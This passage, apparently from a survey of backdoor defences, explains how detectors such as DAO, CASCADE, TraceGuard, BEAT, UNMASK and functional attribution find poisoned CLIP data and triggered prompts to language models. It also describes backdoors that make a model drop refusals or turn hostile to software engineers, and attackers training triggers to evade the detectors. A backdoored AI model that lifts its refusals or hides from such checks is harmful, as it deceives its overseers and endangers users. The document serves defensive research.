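DeDe and BackdoorIDS also caught no backdoor samples when the trigger was a low-frequency change to the image. DeDe's AUROC on this attack was 0.00, where 0.50 is chance level, so it scored almost every triggered image as cleaner than almost every clean one. The embeddings therefore did separate the two groups, but in the opposite direction from the one DeDe relies on. DetectViT's AUROC was at least 0.97 on this attack and four others.

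Depending on the calibration images, the FPR can be much higher than expected under the three-standard-deviation rule. If scores follow a normal distribution, each score should exceed its threshold on about 0.13% of clean images. For BadCLIP, 128 nature photographs gave an FPR of 0.17%, but 128 food photographs gave 8.5%. For TrojViT, 64 food photographs gave 20.3%. The TPR stayed above 88% with every collection, so a poor choice of calibration images mainly increases false alarms.

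An attacker who knows the scores can also train the backdoor to keep them low. For BadViT, this training did not reduce detection, and suppressing both scores cut clean accuracy from 83% to 41%. For BadVision, suppressing the second score alone reduced detection from 96% to zero. It also reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 35%, but barely changed caption quality. *DetectViT* concludes that an attacker cannot suppress the signals without destroying the attack, but an undetected backdoor that works about a third of the time may still be dangerous.

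### Isolated samples in CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Training moves each image's embedding towards the embedding of its own caption and away from the embeddings of other captions. The model can then classify a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a banana".

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for backdoor samples in the 2.3 million captioned web images from CC3M that they could still download. A patch attack on CLIP can succeed at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or about 230 of these images. So few images would be very hard to find with Spectral Signatures or Activation Clustering. Both methods also search within classes, which this data doesn't have.

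The density method takes advantage of the low poisoning rate. The defender trains CLIP on the suspect data, draws random batches of 1,024 images, and looks for images whose embeddings are far from the others in the batch. Backdoor samples form a tight cluster in the full dataset, but small random batches separate them. At a rate of 0.01%, a backdoor sample has a 0.9999^1023, or about 90%, chance of being the only backdoor sample in its batch. Its nearest neighbours are then clean images, which are relatively far away.

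The simplest score is d_k(q), the distance from an image q to its k-th nearest neighbour. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour o:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ_o d_k(q) / d_k(o)

A variant called DAO raises each ratio to the power of the estimated number of dimensions in which the data vary around o. Suppose a triggered truck is 0.9 from its 16th neighbour, and each of its neighbours is 0.6 from its own 16th neighbour. The truck's SLOF is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, while an ordinary image would score about 1. If the estimated number of dimensions is four, the truck's DAO score is 1.5⁴, or about 5.1.

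The table gives AUROCs for two kinds of image encoder. Cognitive Distillation appears for comparison.

| Encoder and attack | Attack success rate | Cognitive Distillation | Distance to neighbour | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, patch | 100% | 0.972 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, clean-label patch | 95.0% | 0.487 | 0.968 | 0.971 |
| ResNet-50, blended | 75.9% | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Transformer, patch | 99.8% | 0.084 | 0.985 | 0.953 |
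| Transformer, clean-label patch | 19.0% | 0.503 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| Transformer, blended | 95.8% | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.845 |
| Transformer, three triggers and targets | 36.2% | 0.517 | 0.783 | 0.868 |

Density is a much more reliable signal here than Cognitive Distillation, whose AUROC on the patch drops from 0.972 to 0.084 when the encoder changes. Detection is generally worse on the transformer. A defender who controls training can avoid this problem by cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on what remains, as Huang and colleagues suggest.

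The logic fails at high poisoning rates. At 10%, a batch would contain about 100 backdoor samples, so the 16th-nearest neighbour of a backdoor sample would probably be another backdoor sample. Huang and colleagues report that detection still works at this rate, but this presumably requires a larger k.

The score needs no clean data, but the defender has to decide how many images to remove. When Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and retrained, the attack success rate fell below 1% for most triggers. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, removing 10% discards about 1,000 clean images for every backdoor sample. Accuracy barely fell because web data contains many useless images, such as placeholders for pictures that no longer exist.

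The highest-ranked images in the original, unpoisoned data also included a birthday cake that appeared 798 times with the same caption. Huang and colleagues recovered a trigger pattern for this image from their own model, and it worked on 92.4% of test images. They found a similar pattern in a popular public CLIP model, where it worked on 98.9%. Nobody seems to have planted this backdoor on purpose. This is a real case of the problem raised in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, since a repeated but innocent image behaves just like an attacker's trigger.

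### CASCADE: using suspected backdoor samples as the reference

Captions can also help reveal backdoor samples. If an attacker adds a trigger to an image of a truck and captions it "a photo of a banana", the text no longer matches the image. Clean and poisoned pairs overlap considerably on CLIP's own similarity score, the obvious measure of this mismatch.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, propose a detector with two stages, called CASCADE. The first stage uses a ready-made captioning model to turn the image into a text embedding, and then computes

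Δ = |cos(image, generated text) − cos(image, actual caption)|

Suppose the truck image has a similarity of 0.8 with the generated text and 0.1 with the banana caption, so its Δ is 0.7. With an accurate caption, the second similarity might be 0.7 and Δ only 0.1. CASCADE accepts the pairs that clearly belong to the group with the lowest Δ values and treats the 100 pairs with the highest values as backdoor samples.

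The second stage sorts the remaining pairs by caption. Poisoned captions describe the same target and often follow a template, so they resemble one another. CASCADE computes each caption's average distance from the 100 suspect captions, and then

p = (1 + number of suspect captions that are at least as far from the other suspects) / 101

If four of the 100 are at least as far away, p is 5/101, or just under 5%. CASCADE accepts the pair as clean if p is at or below a chosen limit.

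CASCADE reverses the conformal method of Xian and colleagues, which compares each input with clean samples and can therefore limit the FPR. CASCADE compares each pair with suspected backdoor samples, so its guarantee limits the share of backdoor samples it misses. The defender needs no clean pairs, but the guarantee holds only if the 100 suspects are backdoor samples and are typical of the other backdoor samples. In a dataset without an attack, all 100 would be clean, and CASCADE would probably flag other clean pairs with similar captions.

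On CC3M with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, CASCADE's average AUROC over nine attacks was 0.987, compared with 0.961 for CLIP's similarity score and 0.929 for DAO. With thresholds set using the true labels to catch every backdoor sample, the average false positive rate was 5.8% for CASCADE, 45.8% for CLIP's similarity score and 7.9% for DAO.

Two of the results for DAO cannot be right as printed. For the blended trigger, Chen and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.845 and an FPR of 3.33% at a TPR of 100%. A detector that finds every backdoor sample at that FPR must have an AUROC of at least 0.967. The figures for the patch trigger conflict in the same way, so it is unclear how large CASCADE's advantage over DAO is.

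Chen and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate from 80.4% to 0.1% by filtering the data with both stages. The first stage alone kept so few clean pairs that ImageNet accuracy was only 30%, compared with 58% for the full method. When an attacker reduced both the mismatch and the resemblance between captions, the AUROC fell to 0.939.

A poisoning rate of 0.01% is enough for a patch attack on CLIP, but Chen and colleagues report results for rates of 0.3% and above. At 0.01%, there might be too few backdoor samples with a clear mismatch to make up the 100 suspects.

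### TraceGuard: signs of a shared lesson

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is based on the premise that a few poisoned samples can change what a large model learns only if they reinforce the same association. This tends to leave repeated patterns in the data, which TraceGuard searches for with public image and text encoders before anyone trains a model on the dataset.

It computes six features for each sample. One of them, image-to-text support, is

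S(i) = (1/k) Σ_j cos(t_i, t_j)

where j runs over the k images most similar to image i (ten in the experiments), and t_i and t_j are caption embeddings. For a truck with a banana caption, the most similar images show trucks and their captions mention trucks, so the support is low. A second feature starts from similar captions and compares their images. Two more look for other disagreements between the image neighbours and the text neighbours. The last two measure how common the caption's most frequent phrase is in the whole dataset, and how much the support rises when TraceGuard deletes a phrase. Deleting "banana" should raise it noticeably.

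TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place a sample in the top 10%. To decide how much to remove, it tries several shares p of the data and chooses the one with the highest value of

p × (c − 2)

where c is the average count inside the removed set minus the average outside it. Suppose c is 3.5 for the top 5% and 2.6 for the top 10%. The values are 0.075 and 0.06, so TraceGuard selects the top 5%. A final step can replace this selection with a more consistent one, such as all samples that share a rare phrase.

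On average across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the backdoor or otherwise poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. VDC, the baseline that caught the most poisoned samples, removed 46.9% of them and 23.0% of the clean ones. Models trained on the filtered data had an attack success rate, or its equivalent, of at most 1% for 13 of the attacks.

Detecting most of the poisoned samples did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poisoned samples in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing every poisoned sample cut the success rate to 1.6%, so the few that TraceGuard missed were enough to keep the attack working.

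On datasets with no attack, TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the data when it came from a single source and 20% when it came from several. This is partly because TraceGuard's decision rule falls back on the smallest share it tried if no share of the data meets its conditions, so it always removes some data. Different sources may also have their own stock phrases and types of image, which would look like repeated patterns.

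The amount removed is therefore weak evidence of an attack, as with mask-aware SPC. TraceGuard also missed the poisoned samples from one attack, BadCLIP++, at all four tested poisoning rates below 5%. When an attacker who knew the method varied the wording of another attack, the share of poisoned samples caught fell from 100% to 12.7%, and the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time after filtering.

### BEAT and NETE: perturbing text

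A backdoor in a language model may have no fixed target output. In one type of attack, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The answers differ by request, so the defender cannot look for a single repeated output.

*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses refusals as the signal instead. Its detector, BEAT, joins each incoming prompt to a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, and checks whether the model still refuses. The model usually still refuses when the incoming prompt is ordinary, or harmful but without the trigger. A prompt with the trigger makes refusal much less likely.

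BEAT and SCALE-UP both depend on a trigger that overrides everything else in the input, even though BEAT flags inputs that change an output and SCALE-UP flags inputs whose output does not change.

BEAT needs only the text of the model's answers. It samples K answers to the probe alone and K answers to the probe with the prompt, keeps roughly the first ten words of each, and converts them to embeddings. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two sets:

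D = min Σ_i,j f_ij d(Y_i, Y′_j)

Y_i and Y′_j are answers from the two sets, and d is the cosine distance between their embeddings. The weights f_ij match the answers so that the total is as small as possible, and each answer's weights add up to 1/K.

Suppose K is 10, the model refuses the probe every time in the same words, and the distance between a refusal and a compliant answer is 0.8. D is then 0.72 if the added prompt makes the model comply in nine of the ten answers, and 0.08 if the model complies in only one.

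Yi and colleagues report an average AUROC above 0.996 across eight attacks and three models, including GPT-3.5-turbo. Computing the detection score requires no clean prompts, but the defender still has to choose a threshold.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports far worse results on five smaller models. BEAT did no better than guessing on four of them, and on the fifth, Llama-3B-Instruct, it caught only 2% of triggered inputs at an FPR of 5%. On two base models, which lack safety training, the AUROCs were 0.04 and 0.10, so clean prompts changed the answers to the probe more than triggered ones did.

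A base model often complies with the probe, so the trigger has no refusal to remove. Such models fall outside BEAT's assumptions, but the result on Llama-3B-Instruct is harder to discount for that reason. A defender should at least check that the model refuses the probe. BEAT selects probes that produce similar answers each time, which does not guarantee refusal because a model could also comply in similar words each time.

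In *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe NETE, a detector that does not depend on refusals. It perturbs a text and evaluates how consistent the resulting discrepancies are. They designed it to work without the poisoned model, extra clean samples or heavy computation, so it can check a dataset before training as well as inputs to a finished model. But because NETE does not use the poisoned model, it cannot measure how strongly a trigger controls that model. It has to find something unusual in the text itself, and a trigger in natural wording may contain little that is unusual.

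### UNMASK: finding the word that does not belong

Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, often many per step. It can also predict a missing token anywhere in the prompt. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use both abilities in their detector, UNMASK.

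UNMASK blanks out each token of the prompt in turn and measures how much the model's first predictions for the answer change. It scores each token's influence as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence at the five positions that change most. This applies the output-consistency idea to individual words, much as Cognitive Distillation searches for the part of an image that determines the output.

Influence alone is not enough, because an answer should depend on the important words in a question. UNMASK therefore also computes how independent a token is of its context:

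independence = m / (m + c)

Here c is the probability that the model assigns to the token given the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability it assigns when the whole prompt is blank. Suppose an ordinary word has an influence of 4, with m = 0.001 and c = 0.099. Its independence is 0.01, and the product of the two scores is 0.04. A trigger with the same influence might have m = 0.002 and c = 0.0005, which gives an independence of 0.8 and a product of 3.2. The prompt's score is the highest product among its tokens, and the token with that product is the suspected trigger.

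Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models, divided into 12 groups. On average, it caught 99.3% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 5%. The best of seven baselines, which looks for tokens to which the model assigns low probability, caught 54.8%. STRIP caught fewer than 10% in every group. But all seven baselines were designed for other kinds of model, and some may not have adapted well.

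The score needs both of its parts, influence and independence. In one setting, influence alone had an AUROC of 0.503. In another, independence alone detected 66% of triggered prompts, while the product of the two detected 99%.

UNMASK needs no clean reference model, but it needs clean prompts to set its threshold. With 50 clean prompts, Wang and colleagues classified 94% to 97% of new prompts correctly. The thresholds for the 40 models ranged from 0.018 to 1.348, so a defender could not simply reuse one model's threshold for another. On models without a backdoor, the false positive rate was 5.2% to 7.6%.

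UNMASK still detected every triggered prompt at a false positive rate of 5% when the trigger was an ordinary word such as "please". When an attacker trained the model to reduce the trigger's influence on the first predictions, the attack success rate fell from 82% to 6%. A trigger that depends on the meaning of the whole prompt would probably be harder for UNMASK to detect, since no single word would have to look out of place.

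### Activations and a trigger without a fixed phrase

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests a trigger of that kind. The model receives a short biography of the user followed by a request, and gives a hostile reply if the biography describes a software engineer. No fixed phrase activates the backdoor, so the model has to infer the user's occupation.

The test compares several activation detectors with a new method, functional attribution. The new method makes many slightly different versions of the model's parameters and records the loss on each input under each version. Inputs that rely on the same parts of the model should become easier or harder together. The score of an input x is

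score(x) = the average over i of Corr( ℓ(z_i; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) )

where z_i is a trusted sample, w is a version of the parameters, ℓ is the loss, and ŷ is the original model's own answer to x. Corr is the correlation across versions, and a low score is suspicious.

Suppose the losses on a trusted sample under three versions are 1.0, 1.4 and 1.2. If the losses on a clean input are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, they rise and fall with those of the trusted sample, so the correlation is 1. If the losses on a triggered input are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, their correlation with the trusted sample's losses is 0.

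The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2B, a small language model. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the clean average, is essentially the score that Xian and colleagues use. TED follows an input's activations from layer to layer. In the last row, the attacker also trained the model to make clean and triggered activations hard to separate.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Functional attribution |
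|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after 1,024 training samples | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 training samples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Mahalanobis distance works well on a fixed tag that the model has learned thoroughly, but it performs close to chance on the contextual trigger. A software engineer's biography is ordinary text, so its activations need not be far from the average. TED does better in both difficult cases, so the activations still contain some information even when their distance from the average is of little use.

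The comparison includes no output-consistency detector for language models, so it does not show whether one would have done better. Functional attribution is neither an output-consistency method nor an activation-based one. Like IBD-PSC, it changes the model's parameters and observes the effect on the output, but it checks for similarity to trusted samples rather than stability.

The same method works on images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, its best version for screening inputs one at a time had an average defence rating of 0.928, compared with 0.833 for STRIP, the best baseline. The rating is 0.5 for a defence that changes nothing and 1 for one that eliminates a fully successful attack without losing accuracy. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the best ratings were 0.63 for functional attribution and 0.59 for the baselines. These ratings use the best threshold for each detector, which the researchers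 chose with labelled samples.

Functional attribution needs trusted samples because its score consists of correlations with them. The model must have answered these samples correctly and in its normal way. Detection declined only gradually as the share of trusted samples carrying the trigger rose to 5%.

### Trusting a model instead of a dataset

CASCADE and TraceGuard need no clean samples from the defender, but they assume the public encoders they use are clean. If such an encoder had learned the same trigger, it could place triggered images close to the target's captions and hide the mismatch. The birthday-cake backdoor in a public CLIP model shows this assumption can fail even without an attacker. The density method avoids this assumption by training an encoder on the suspect data, but this requires a full training run.

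| Detector | Trusted samples | What else the defender relies on |
|---|---|---|
| DetectViT | 64–128 unrelated images, for the thresholds | A transformer with a CLS token |
| BackdoorIDS | None | Embeddings that change when masking removes the trigger |
| CLIP density | None | A good guess at how much data to remove |
| CASCADE | None | Clean public encoders, and about 100 obvious backdoor samples |
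| TraceGuard | None | Clean public encoders |
| NETE | None | Text that responds unusually to perturbation |
| BEAT | None for the score | A model that reliably refuses the probe |
| UNMASK | 50 prompts in the tests, for the threshold | A masked diffusion model, and a trigger that does not fit its context |
| Functional attribution | A trusted set, for the score itself | Access to the model's parameters |
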